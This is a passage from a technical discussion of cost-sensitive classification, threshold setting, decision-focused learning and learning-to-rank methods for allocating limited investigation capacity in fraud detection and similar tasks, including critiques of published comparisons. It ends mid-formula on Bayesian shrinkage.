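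The factor sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) makes this loss harder to minimise than cross-entropy. If the model gives the €1,000 fraud a score of 0.1% instead of 10%, the mistake is worse, but the gradient shrinks from −89.1 to about −1. Höppner and colleagues found that cslogit could end up with quite different coefficients at nearly the same cost. To stabilise the result, they start it from an ordinary logistic regression and penalise large coefficients.

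Minimising average expected cost also changes what the scores mean. For a payment with true probability p, the expected cost is pA + s(c − pA). This is linear in s, so it is lowest at s = 1 if pA exceeds c and at s = 0 otherwise, and a flexible enough model would learn decisions rather than probabilities. In the six-case example, it would score all six cases close to 1, so the bank couldn't use the scores to choose which two to check. The bank could replace c with c + λh in the loss, but it would have to guess at training time how busy the team will be, and retrain the model when staffing changes. With calibrated scores from an ordinary model, the bank can adjust to any λ by changing only the threshold.

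### When the amounts are unknown

In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan studied a charity that pays $0.68 for each letter asking a past donor for another gift. The charity doesn't know in advance how much each person will give, so it should write when the probability of a gift exceeds $0.68 divided by the predicted gift. A predicted gift of $10 justifies a letter at any probability above 6.8%, and a predicted gift of $50 justifies one at any probability above 1.4%.

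Only about 5% of the 95,412 people in the training data gave anything, so these thresholds lie close to the average response rate, and small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the decision. A standard decision tree estimates these probabilities badly. The usual method of simplifying trees reduces it to a single group that predicts no gift from anyone, which is about 95% accurate but useless for choosing recipients. Without simplification, the tree forms tiny groups with extreme response rates. If two of the four people in a group gave, the tree predicts a 50% chance of a gift from the next person like them.

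Zadrozny and Elkan correct this by blending each group's rate with the overall average. In their setting, this is equivalent to adding 200 imaginary people to every group, ten of whom gave. The group of four then has a predicted probability of 12 in 204, or 5.9%, so a member expected to give $10 no longer gets a letter. Across the test data, the range of predictions narrowed from 0–100% to 2.2–10.2%, and the mean squared error fell from 0.102 to 0.096.

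The size of the gift needs its own model. A companion paper, *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001), identifies two difficulties in building one. First, the people most likely to give in these data tend to give less, so using one average gift for everyone would overvalue reliable small donors and undervalue rare large ones. Second, the amounts are known only for people who gave. They aren't typical of everyone on the mailing list, so a formula fitted only to them can be badly wrong for people who seldom give. The paper's solution builds on a method by the economist James Heckman, which first estimates how likely each person is to give and then uses that estimate when predicting the amount. Tax audits have the same problem, because the office sees the underpaid sum only on returns it examined.

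When an amount is unknown, a bank must average its possible values before calculating the threshold. If a fraud is equally likely to cost €100 or €1,900, the average loss is €1,000, so the threshold for a €10 check is €10 ÷ €1,000, or 1%. Calculating a threshold for each loss (10% and 0.5%) and then averaging them would give 5.3%, which is far too high.

Costs can also be unknown during training but known by the time of the decision. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, treat them as random and train the model to minimise the expected cost over all the values they might take. The correct threshold is q, the cost of a false alarm as a share of the two error costs added together. Suppose the two costs add up to 1 and every q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A negative case with score p causes a false alarm, at a cost of q, whenever q is below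 p, so its average cost is p²/2. By the same reasoning, a positive case costs (1 − p)²/2 on average. These are half the squared errors of the prediction, so training with ordinary squared error already gives every q equal weight. Other assumptions about q lead to other losses, including cross-entropy. The shadow price of staff time is also unknown during training but known, at least roughly, on the day.

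Komisarenko and Kull tested these losses on neural networks that classify images. Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, reports that a loss that assumes the two errors cost about the same was among the best ten of 63 candidates on 53% of 99 cost measures. It often beat cross-entropy even when evaluated at quite different costs, so the best loss for training need not match the costs in use. But on one set of chest X-rays, with false alarms at about a tenth of the total cost, it did 3% worse than the best standard loss. Fraud thresholds are often below a tenth, and none of these tests used fraud data.

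### A comparison on nine data sets

Studies often compare new cost-sensitive methods only with an ordinary model, and that model's threshold can decide the result. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) notes that hardly any of the many studies on the public European card data state their threshold, and infers that they used the default of 0.5. A method that beats an ordinary model at 0.5 may do so only because 0.5 is a bad threshold for that model.

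Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues separated the two effects in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022). They used nine public data sets, two each from fraud detection, direct marketing and customer retention, and three from credit scoring. The data sets have between 7,032 and 590,540 cases, of which 0.16% to 27% are positive. On each data set they trained nine models, pairing logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting with each of three training objectives: cross-entropy, weighted cross-entropy and average expected cost.

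They then applied nine threshold rules to every model. Two rules base the threshold on each case's own costs, one with the model's raw scores and the other with scores calibrated by isotonic regression, which replaces them with observed frequencies while keeping the cases in order. Two more do the same with average costs. Three use the threshold that worked best on separate validation data, judged by case-specific costs, average costs or F1, a measure of accuracy that ignores costs. The last two set the threshold at the share of positives in the data and at 0.5.

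The results are savings relative to the cheaper of two trivial policies, acting on every case or acting on none. A model that costs the same as the cheaper policy scores 0, and one that costs more has a negative score. The table shows average savings across the nine data sets for four of the threshold rules. The tuned threshold is chosen using case-specific costs.

| Model | Training loss | Case-specific threshold | Case-specific, calibrated | Tuned threshold | 0.5 |
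|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| | Weighted | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | Expected cost | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| | Weighted | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | Expected cost | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gradient boosting | Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
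| | Weighted | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | Expected cost | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The threshold mattered much more than the training loss. Ordinary boosting and ordinary neural networks had savings of 0.13 and 0.12 at the default threshold, and both reached 0.41 with case-specific thresholds. The best result for csboost was 0.39. At a threshold of 0.5, csboost beat ordinary boosting by 0.25, so testing only that threshold would suggest that cost-sensitive training is essential. When every model had a suitable threshold, cost-sensitive training improved only logistic regression, and only from 0.36 to 0.38.

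The weighted models show the double counting described above. The weighted neural network saved 0.40 at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.13 with case-specific thresholds, and calibration raised that to 0.36. Savings from the models trained on expected cost varied much less with the threshold, as one would expect if their scores are already close to 0 or 1. This makes them a safer choice for a bank whose software has a fixed threshold.

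Results varied widely between the data sets behind these averages. On the charity's mailing data, the models trained with costs had slightly negative savings on average under every threshold rule. Given one donor and one non-donor, they ranked the donor higher about 51% of the time, which is barely better than chance, and no threshold can make up for that. With data this varied, a gap of 0.02 between two averages is too small to show that ordinary boosting is better than csboost. It is safer to conclude only that building costs into the loss brought no clear benefit for flexible models.

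The comparison also assumes that the bank can act on any number of cases. In the six-case example, checking everything costs €60, while checking only C and D costs €420 on average, including losses from missed fraud. Checking C and D is the best choice for a team that can check only two cases, but its savings by this measure would be −6. The results therefore show how well a model and threshold separate cases worth acting on from the rest, but not how well the model ranks the cases that pass.

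### When cost-sensitive training helps

Höppner and colleagues found larger gains from cost-sensitive training, even though they gave every model the case-specific threshold. On the European card data, which contain 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, they repeatedly trained on one half and tested on the other. On average, cslogit cost about €2,006 less per test than ordinary logistic regression, and csboost cost about €169 less than ordinary boosting. On 31,763 transfers from a large bank, the gains were €0.62 a transfer for cslogit and €3.25 for csboost.

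They point out that even a saving of €0.62 per transfer adds up for a bank with over 100,000 transactions a day. But the data cover almost a year and 1.6% of the transfers are fraudulent, so this is presumably a sample with a much higher fraud rate than the bank's daily traffic. The saving per transfer would probably be smaller across all transactions.

Poor calibration could explain part of csboost's gain on the bank's data, since Höppner and colleagues apply the threshold c/A directly to the models' scores. A third of the frauds in these data are for more than €5,000, where the threshold is below 0.2%. Each training half has only about 250 frauds, which is too few to estimate such small probabilities well. Among 1,000 similar transfers, a fraud rate of 0.1% means one fraud and a rate of 0.3% means three. A model trained on expected cost only has to learn which side of the threshold a payment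 falls on, so it can do well where an ordinary model's small probabilities are unreliable.

Vanderschueren and colleagues found that calibrating the ordinary models didn't help. Their Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.07 before and after. Calibration lowered the score of the models trained on expected cost from between 0.19 and 0.24 to 0.07 or 0.08. But errors in very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. Predicting 2% for cases with a true probability of 1% raises it by only 0.0001, but reverses the decision on a payment with a threshold of 1.5%. A bank with large sums at stake should therefore check calibration separately for its low-scoring, high-value payments.

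The other reason to train with costs is that the model may be too simple to represent the true probabilities, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, construct an example in which the true probability depends on the ratio of two features, x₁/x₂. For any threshold, a straight line separates the cases with probabilities above the threshold from the rest, and the slope of that line depends on the threshold.

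A linear model can represent each of these lines but can't reproduce all the probabilities at once. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the best fit gives x₂ no weight, so the boundary is vertical on a graph with x₁ on the horizontal axis. Changing the threshold moves this boundary left or right but doesn't tilt it, so no threshold gives the right decisions when the two errors have different costs. Training with a suitable cost-sensitive loss produces the tilted line directly.

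This fits the small gain for logistic regression in the comparison on nine data sets. More flexible models can come closer to the true probabilities, and with unlimited data and flexibility the two approaches lead to the same decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points to a related explanation for neural networks. If a network can separate the classes in its training data perfectly, reweighting the examples makes little difference to what it finally learns. But misspecification doesn't explain why csboost gained more than cslogit on the bank's transfers, since boosting is the more flexible method.

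Finocchiaro and colleagues also found that cost-sensitive training generally had an advantage on standard public data sets, particularly with very simple models. A tax office that has to use a short scorecard it can explain in court therefore has more reason to use cost-sensitive training than a bank that uses boosted trees and can check their calibration.

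## Training a model for the allocation it will serve

A prediction error costs a team nothing unless it changes which cases the team picks. Suppose the team has time for only one case and must choose between C, worth €490 on average, and D, worth €290. One model predicts €1,000 for C and €100 for D. Both predictions are far off, but the team picks C and loses nothing. Another model predicts €380 for C and €390 for D. These predictions are much closer to the true averages, but the team picks D and gives up €200 on average.

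Ordinary training would select the second model, because its squared errors add up to 22,100, compared with 296,200 for the first. This is a weakness of the two-stage method, which first fits a model to predict outcomes and then optimises the allocation using those predictions. Decision-focused learning instead fits the model so that its predictions lead to good decisions. Learning to rank, a related approach, fits a model to put tasks in the right order without predicting what each one is worth.

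Training on average expected cost, as csboost does, goes only part of the way, because it still treats every case separately.

### Regret

Let v be the list of true payoffs, u the list of predicted payoffs, and x(v) the selection that would be best if the payoffs were v. Writing v·x for the total payoff of the tasks in selection x, the regret of the predictions is

v·x(v) − v·x(u).

Regret is the payoff of the best possible selection minus the payoff of the selection the team makes. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) use regret to train models in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* and call it the SPO loss, after the title. They define it using costs instead of payoffs, which only reverses the signs.

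Predictions affect regret only by determining which cases the team selects. If a model multiplied all its predictions by ten, the team would pick the same cases and regret wouldn't change. A model trained on regret alone can therefore produce predictions that appear to be in euros but aren't on that scale, so a manager shouldn't compare them with the shadow price of an hour.

In practice, the training data contain outcomes, not expected payoffs. An investigated case like C turns out to be worth either €4,990 or −€10. With hindsight, a team with one slot would check C when it is a fraud, D when only D is, and neither when both are genuine, and would average about €766. A team that always checks C averages €490, so its regret is €276, even though that is the best choice without hindsight. A team that always checks D has a regret of €476. No model can bring average regret to zero here, but choosing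 C still gives €200 less regret on average than choosing D, so the model with the lowest average regret picks C.

Regret is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. Suppose the true payoffs are €490 for C and €290 for D, and the model predicts €380 for C. Regret is then zero if the model predicts anything less than €380 for D, and €200 if it predicts anything more. Most training methods adjust a model by small steps in whichever direction reduces the loss. Here, a small step usually leaves regret unchanged, so it doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Elmachtoub and Grigas also show that minimising the number of errors in yes-or-no classification, which can be NP-hard, is a special case of minimising regret.

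Ties cause another problem. If a model predicts zero for every task, all selections look equally good. If the loss assumed that the team happened to pick the best one, this useless model would have no regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore assume that the team picks the worst of the tied selections.

### A substitute for regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with a loss that is easier to minimise, which they call SPO+. In terms of payoffs, it is

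max over x of (2u − v)·x − 2u·x(v) + v·x(v).

If the team must choose either C or D, the loss simplifies to 200 − 2(u_C − u_D), or zero if that is negative. The loss is zero when the model predicts a lead for C of at least €100, half the true lead. It grows by €2 for every euro the predicted lead falls below €100.

| Prediction for C | Prediction for D | Squared error | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
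| €1,000 | €100 | 296,200 | €0 | €0 |
| €380 | €390 | 22,100 | €200 | €220 |
| €400 | €390 | 18,100 | €0 | €180 |
| €490 | €290 | 0 | €0 | €0 |

In the third row, the team makes the right choice by a narrow margin. The SPO+ loss is still €180, so training pushes the model to widen that margin.

Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the formula from regret in three steps, none of which lowers its value. First, they consider all possible selections instead of only those that look best under the predictions, but subtract from each selection's regret α times the predicted payoff it gives up. For a large enough α, this still equals the original regret in problems with linear constraints. They then fix α at 2 for every training example. Finally, they replace the predicted payoff of the selection that looks best with the predicted payoff of the selection that is actually best. The result is convex in the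 predictions, so for a linear model, small steps downhill lead to the overall minimum.

The program finds the direction of each step by solving the selection problem again with the adjusted payoffs 2u − v. It raises the predictions for tasks that are only in the best selection and lowers those for tasks that are only in the new one. In the second row of the table, the adjusted payoffs are €270 for C and €490 for D. The program selects D, so training raises the prediction for C and lowers the one for D.

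Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret under certain conditions, mainly that payoffs vary continuously and are symmetric around their average. They give examples in which SPO+ leads to the wrong decision when one of these two conditions fails.

Fraud breaks both conditions. Take C by itself, and let the team either check it or leave it alone. Checking earns €4,990 with a probability of 10% and loses €10 otherwise. For a prediction u between −€5 and €2,495, the average SPO+ loss is

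0.1 × (4,990 − 2u) + 0.9 × (2u + 10).

This rises by €1.60 for every euro added to u, so training lowers the prediction to −€5. The team then does not investigate a case worth €490 on average. SPO+ behaves somewhat like a median here, and checking C usually turns up a false alarm. A bank could avoid this by training on expected payoffs instead of raw outcomes, but it would first need the calibrated probabilities that a two-stage method uses.

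### Learning to rank under limited capacity

If tasks are equally long, the team only needs them in the right order. Vanderschueren and colleagues' result for uncertain capacity gives the expected payoff of an ordered list as w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where wⱼ is the probability that the team reaches place j. In their 2024 study, they note that this sum has the same form as discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of the quality of search results. That measure adds up the relevance of each result, discounted by how far down the page it appears.

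The usual discount for place j, 1/log₂(j + 1), suits a reader who loses interest gradually, but an investigation team stops because its capacity is limited. The table compares this discount with the study's capacity weights, which are based on a lognormal distribution of capacity with a median of 100 tasks.

| Place in the list | Usual discount | Probability that the team reaches it |
|---|---|---|
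| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The team would almost certainly check a fraud in place 10, yet moving it to place 1 more than triples its value under the usual discount. Moving a fraud from place 1,000 to place 100 increases its value by only half, although its chance of being checked rises from 1% to 50%.

The usual measure also converts a relevance grade t into a gain of 2ᵗ − 1. This works for grades from 0 to 4, but for payoffs in euros it would make €51 count twice as much as €50. Vanderschueren and colleagues use the payoff itself as the gain, then divide the total by that of a perfect ordering, so that a perfect list scores 1.

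A task's position depends on the scores of all the others, so this measure changes in jumps, as regret does. Vanderschueren and colleagues optimise it with LambdaMART, a method that builds on gradient boosting. XGBoost, a widely used software package, bases its default ranking objective on the same method, according to its *Learning to Rank* documentation.

LambdaMART starts by ranking the training tasks by their current scores. It then looks at pairs. Suppose task i paid more than task j, their scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, and they are now in places a and b. Leaving out constants, the method pushes sᵢ up and sⱼ down by

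|(wₐ − w_b)(rᵢ − rⱼ)| / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

The numerator is the change in the list's expected payoff if the two tasks traded places, the same product as in the proof that sorting is optimal. The denominator shrinks the push when the model already scores i well above j. The method adds up the pushes on each task from all its pairs and fits a small decision tree to predict these totals from the tasks' features. It then adds the tree to the model and ranks the tasks again. The finished model scores one item at a time, even though training compares pairs, as the search company Vespa explains in its documentation. A bank can therefore score a new alert as soon as it arrives.

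For example, suppose that on a past day B and C were frauds and D was genuine, so their payoffs were €390, €4,990 and −€10. The model ranked them D, B, C, and the probabilities of reaching the three places were 1, 0.6 and 0.2. Swapping D and C would have added 0.8 × €5,000 = €4,000 to the list's expected payoff. Swapping B and C would have added €1,840, and swapping D and B €160. Training therefore pushes C up strongly and D down, and moves B much less.

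If capacity is fixed at k cases, swapping two cases in the ranking matters only when one is in the top k and the other isn't. Training then doesn't depend on the order among cases the team will check anyway, or among those it will never reach.

Ranking by payoff avoids the problem that SPO+ has with fraud, because each push is proportional to the difference in payoff between the two cases. A case like C pays more than one like D 10% of the time, by €4,700 on average, and D pays more 27% of the time, by €1,000. With equal scores and the same places at stake, the average push is proportional to €470 in favour of C and €270 in favour of D. The €200 difference equals the difference in expected payoff, so C ends up ahead.

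However, the scores only rank the cases, so the team can't divide them by hours to compare a short case with a long one, or use them to decide when a case isn't worth €10. Vanderschueren and colleagues don't cover tasks that need different amounts of resources, and leave them to future work. The team also has to retrain the model if capacity changes a lot.

Training can also be slow, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tasks, according to an earlier version of the study by Vanderschueren and colleagues. One of their fraud data sets has 590,540 transactions, which would form about 174 billion pairs if treated as a single list. Ranking software usually works with groups, such as the results of one search, and a bank could treat each day's alerts as a group. A day with 1,000 alerts has only about 500,000 pairs, and its weights would match the choice the team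 faces.

### A test on fourteen data sets

Vanderschueren and colleagues compared ranking with classification on 14 data sets, of which seven came from credit scoring, three from fraud detection, two from direct marketing and two from customer retention. The smallest has 1,986 cases and the largest has 3.6 million. They tested four models, all of which use gradient boosting. Xgboost is an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, while csboost is trained to minimise average expected cost. LambdaMART is trained to rank positive cases above negative ones, and csLambdaMART is trained to rank cases by payoff.

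Expected precision is the share of positive cases among those the team is likely to reach, weighted by the probability of reaching them. The table also shows expected profit relative to a perfect ordering and the rank correlation between each model's list and the actual payoffs. All figures are averages over the 14 data sets.

| Model | Expected precision | Expected profit | Correlation with payoffs |
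|---|---|---|---|
| xgboost | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| csboost | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| LambdaMART | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| csLambdaMART | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

LambdaMART had the highest precision and csLambdaMART the highest profit. The same was true when the team checked a fixed number of cases from the top of the list. Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that learning to rank is better than classification for allocating limited resources.

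The significance test ranks the four models from first to fourth on each data set and compares their average ranks. With only 14 data sets, two averages have to differ by about 1.2 places to be significant at the 5% level. The difference in profit between LambdaMART and xgboost was not significant. On the area under the cumulative profit curve, which gives equal weight to every possible number of checks, csLambdaMART's lead over xgboost and csboost was not significant either.

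Results varied more between data sets than the published article suggests. It gives a standard deviation of 0.05 for each average profit, while the earlier version gives 0.16 to 0.19 for the same averages. The earlier figures are roughly √14 times the published ones, so the published ones are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average rather than the spread of the results.

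A more serious weakness of the profit comparison is that xgboost's list seems to have been sorted by predicted probability of success, although the study proves that the right two-stage method sorts tasks by expected payoff. The study describes its two-stage method as assigning tasks by that probability, and the correlations also suggest that xgboost's list was made this way.

In one of the retention data sets, contacting a customer who pays A a month earns 12A if the customer was about to leave and costs 2A otherwise. If the probability of leaving is p, the expected payoff is A(14p − 2). Sorting by this formula puts large accounts that are unlikely to leave at the bottom, where their actual payoffs usually place them too, so even a mediocre estimate of p should give a clearly positive correlation with payoffs. The correlation for xgboost is close to zero. Vanderschueren and colleagues attribute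 this to the model not taking payoffs into account, but a list sorted by probability times amount would have taken them into account.

If this reading is correct, the gap in profit between 0.21 and 0.36 comes from both using the payoffs and learning to rank. Adding ranking alone raises profit by 0.04 from xgboost to LambdaMART, and by 0.06 from csboost to csLambdaMART. Ranking would therefore account for about 27% to 40% of the gap, and payoffs for the rest.

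Even the comparison with csboost may favour ranking, because csboost's scores tend towards 0 or 1 and so barely separate the worthwhile cases from each other. The study does not test the most obvious competitor, an ordinary model whose calibrated probabilities are combined with the payoffs before sorting. There is reason to expect it to do well. In Wu's experiment on card payments, multiplying the score by the amount doubled the share of fraudulent dollars caught, and in their 2022 study Vanderschueren and colleagues found that the decision rule generally mattered more than a task-specific training loss. Other researchers could add the comparison, because Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues have published the code for the two studies, with links to nine of the 14 data sets.

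The precision results are better evidence for learning to rank. If every positive case counts equally, sorting by probability is the right two-stage method, and LambdaMART still did better, with a precision of 0.66 against 0.50 for xgboost. But xgboost also had lower precision than csboost and csLambdaMART, neither of which is trained to maximize precision. An ordinary classifier should do well on this measure, so xgboost's settings may have been poorly suited to ranking the top of the list.

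Vanderschueren and colleagues also argue that traditional measures are a poor guide when capacity is limited, because xgboost had the best average precision, 0.94, and the worst expected precision. Average precision normally summarises how well a model ranks positive cases across the whole list, and 0.94 is implausibly high for that here. Given the reported spread of 0.05, the score on any one data set can't have been below about 0.74, yet only 5% of the people in the charity's mailing data gave anything, and models in the 2022 study could barely tell them from the rest. The measure probably includes the negative cases, which are far more numerous. That would explain why it is such a poor guide to the top of the list, but it wouldn't be evidence against average precision as people normally use it.

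### A cap on the number of flags

A team that knows the exact probabilities and wants to find as many frauds as possible doesn't need a special training method. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) prove this in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* for a model that may flag only a fixed share of cases. The best rule flags a case when its likelihood ratio, L, exceeds a cut-off chosen so that the flags exactly fill the cap. L measures how much more common the case's features are among frauds than among genuine cases.

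If a share π of all cases are fraudulent, a case with ratio L has a probability of fraud of

πL / (πL + 1 − π).

The probability rises with L, so a cut-off on L selects the same cases as working down a list sorted by probability until capacity runs out. This result closely resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the test most likely to detect a real effect at a given false-alarm rate.

Choosing this cut-off is equivalent to reweighting the two classes, as in Elkan's method, except that the team's capacity determines the weights.

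Fraiman and Fraiman add that the best rule coincides with an ordinary classifier whenever that classifier stays within the cap. This conflicts with their own proof that the best rule always fills the cap. Their objective counts only detected frauds, not the cost of checks, so an extra flag never lowers it.

One way to compare models that exceed the investigation cap is to multiply each model's detection rate by the share of its flagged cases that the team can check. If a model catches 80% of frauds but flags twice as many cases as the team can check, its adjusted detection rate is 40%. This assumes that the team picks flagged cases at random, which is too pessimistic for a team that can sort them by score.

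Fraiman and Fraiman tested the approach on 25,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, resampling the data so that between 0.5% and 5% defaulted. In one example, 200 of 10,000 clients default and the bank can review 600. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, would find fewer than one of the 200 on average at its standard threshold. With the threshold set to flag 600 clients, it would find about 60. They call this a 187-fold improvement, but reviewing 600 clients at random would find 12 on average. As with the cost-sensitive models, the gain comes mostly from replacing an unsuitable standard threshold, which any two-stage method would do.

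### Why an imperfect model can gain

Training for a particular capacity can help when the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are frauds, the team can check 100, and the model can use the answer to only one yes-or-no question about each case. For the first question, the answer is yes in 400 cases, including 44 frauds, and no in 600, including six frauds. For the second, the answer is yes in 100 cases, including 20 frauds, and no in 900, including 30 frauds.

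The first question predicts better overall, with a total cross-entropy of 172 compared with 182 for the second, so ordinary training would select it. But it gives the team 400 equally suspicious cases, and checking 100 of them finds 11 frauds on average, compared with 20 using the second question. Much of the first question's advantage comes from identifying 600 cases as very safe, which doesn't help a team that wouldn't have checked them anyway. A more flexible model could use both questions, and ordinary training would then have less need to trade accuracy on one part of the list for accuracy on another.

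Fraiman and Fraiman show two ways to benefit from this. The first keeps the usual training method but changes how its settings are chosen. The nearest-neighbour method estimates the probability of default from the k most similar past clients. At every default rate they tried, choosing k to maximise detections under the cap worked better than choosing it to maximise overall accuracy, and the gain was largest when defaults were rarest. Accuracy is a poor criterion for rare defaults, just as it was for the charity's rare donors. An organisation can keep its training method and test its settings at the capacity it expects to have.

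The second way changes the model itself. A support vector machine scores a new case by its similarity to certain training cases, called support vectors. Ordinary training picks them to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin. Fraiman and Fraiman train such a machine in the usual way, then build a smaller one from its support vectors. They start with none and repeatedly add the vector that most increases detections under the cap, resetting the threshold each time. In the experiments, they kept 30 of roughly 100 support vectors.

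Fraiman and Fraiman compared three versions over 30 random runs. The ordinary support vector machine detected almost nothing at its default threshold. Setting the threshold to fill the cap improved it substantially, but the version with selected support vectors did best in most settings, and its advantage was larger when the cap was higher. This is fair evidence that training for capacity can improve the order of cases as well as the cut-off. However, they kept the ordinary machine's other settings fixed to isolate the effect of the threshold, and part of the advantage might disappear if those settings were also tuned for detections under the cap. In their earlier comparison of methods with adjusted thresholds, random forests always did better than support vector machines, so a bank could also start with a better model.

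### When joint training helps

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested how the benefit of SPO+ depends on how wrong the model is. In their main experiment, the task was to find the cheapest route across a five-by-five grid with 40 road segments, whose costs depended on five features. SPO+ and ordinary regression were both limited to linear models, while the true costs followed polynomials of degree 1 to 8. Elmachtoub and Grigas ran 50 simulations for each combination of settings and measured regret on 10,000 new examples.

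At degrees 1 and 2, where a linear formula is right or nearly right, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly better on noisy data. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. A random forest, which can fit curves, matched SPO+ with 5,000 training examples but did worse with 100 or 1,000. An experiment on choosing investments gave similar results, although the true relationship had to be more strongly curved before SPO+ had an advantage. The random errors in both experiments were symmetric, which favours SPO+, so fraud payoffs would be a harder test.

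One of their examples shows how a bad prediction can give a good decision. A driver chooses between two roads whose costs are curved functions of a single feature. If a straight line is fitted to each road's cost by least squares, the lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. Fitting the lines to minimise regret instead makes them cross where the better road changes, even though they look nothing like the data.

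When the model is right, the two-stage method has an advantage because it learns from more of the data. Suppose the expected payoff of a case increases linearly with one feature, and the team should check every case above the point where the line crosses zero. The two-stage method fits the line to all past cases and finds the crossing point. With n cases, the error in its estimate of that point shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

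A method that minimises regret directly would instead choose the cut-off that would have earned the most in the past. Two cut-offs a small distance d apart differ only in the cases between them. Ignoring constants, there are nd such cases among n past cases, with an expected payoff of about d each, so the better cut-off should earn about nd² more. But the total payoff of those cases also varies by chance, by about √(nd). The method can reliably identify the better cut-off only if nd² is larger than √(nd), which means that d must be larger than about 1/n^(1/3), so it can't locate the best cut-off more precisely than that.

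The loss per case from a misplaced cut-off grows with the square of the distance. With 1,000 times as much data, the two-stage method's loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the direct method's falls by a factor of only 100. If the true relationship is curved, the fitted line may cross zero in the wrong place no matter how much data there is, and the direct method eventually has the lower loss. SPO+ lies between the two methods because it also uses the size of each payoff. This is consistent with the small advantage of least squares in the experiments where the linear formula was right.

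Accurate predictions can also lead to bad decisions if the planner combines them incorrectly. Suppose that half the frauds of a certain type are for €200, and acting saves the bank 90% of the money. The other half are for €5,000, and acting saves only 10%. Separate models might correctly predict an average amount of €2,600 and an average share saved of 50%, which multiply to €1,300. But the true average saving is €340, because the bank saves the smallest share of the largest sums. Training on decisions avoids this error because it scores each selection by the money saved. A two-stage method can avoid it too, by predicting the euros saved with a single model. The optimiser needs only the average payoff of each task if the total payoff is the sum of the tasks' payoffs.

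Joint training has nevertheless done well in broader comparisons. *Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime* (2024) tested 11 methods on eight problems, including one with industrial data on choosing combinations of advertisements. Joint methods beat two-stage methods on seven of the eight, but no design was best on every problem. Such results depend on how good the predictive models are. *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* notes that studies of SPO often use classical optimisation problems and only a few kinds of model. An organisation with a flexible, well-tuned model may gain less than these benchmarks suggest.

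Joint training also takes more computing. SPO+ solves a selection problem for every training example on each pass through the data. With 1,000 past days and 100 passes, that is 100,000 problems. If each is a large knapsack problem that takes two seconds to solve, training takes more than two days. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* (Schutte, Berden and colleagues, 2026) identifies this repeated solving as a drawback of otherwise effective methods and proposes cost-sensitive regression as a more scalable way to train. A fraud team whose alerts all take about the same time hardly has this problem, because it can solve each selection problem by sorting a list.

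## What prediction errors cost, and when more staff help more than a better model

However a team trains its model, some estimates will be too high and others too low. The team investigates the cases with the highest estimates, so it tends to pick cases that the model has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs even if the estimates are right on average across all cases.

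Suppose 100 cases are each worth €100, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of €50. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about €225. A team that checks the ten cases with the highest estimates will expect about €187 from each and get €100. Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in classroom auctions for a jar worth $8.00 averaged $10.01.

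The team in this example is disappointed but hasn't chosen badly, since all the cases are worth the same. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for both disappointment and bad choices when someone tries to pick the best of three options. The true values are evenly spaced, and all values are measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
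|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An investigator who only has to choose a case can ignore a general overestimate of payoffs, but a manager who uses the predicted payoffs to argue for more staff can't ignore it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction for experiments that compare several treatments.

### Correcting the estimates

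Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards a typical value. If the true payoffs of similar cases have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

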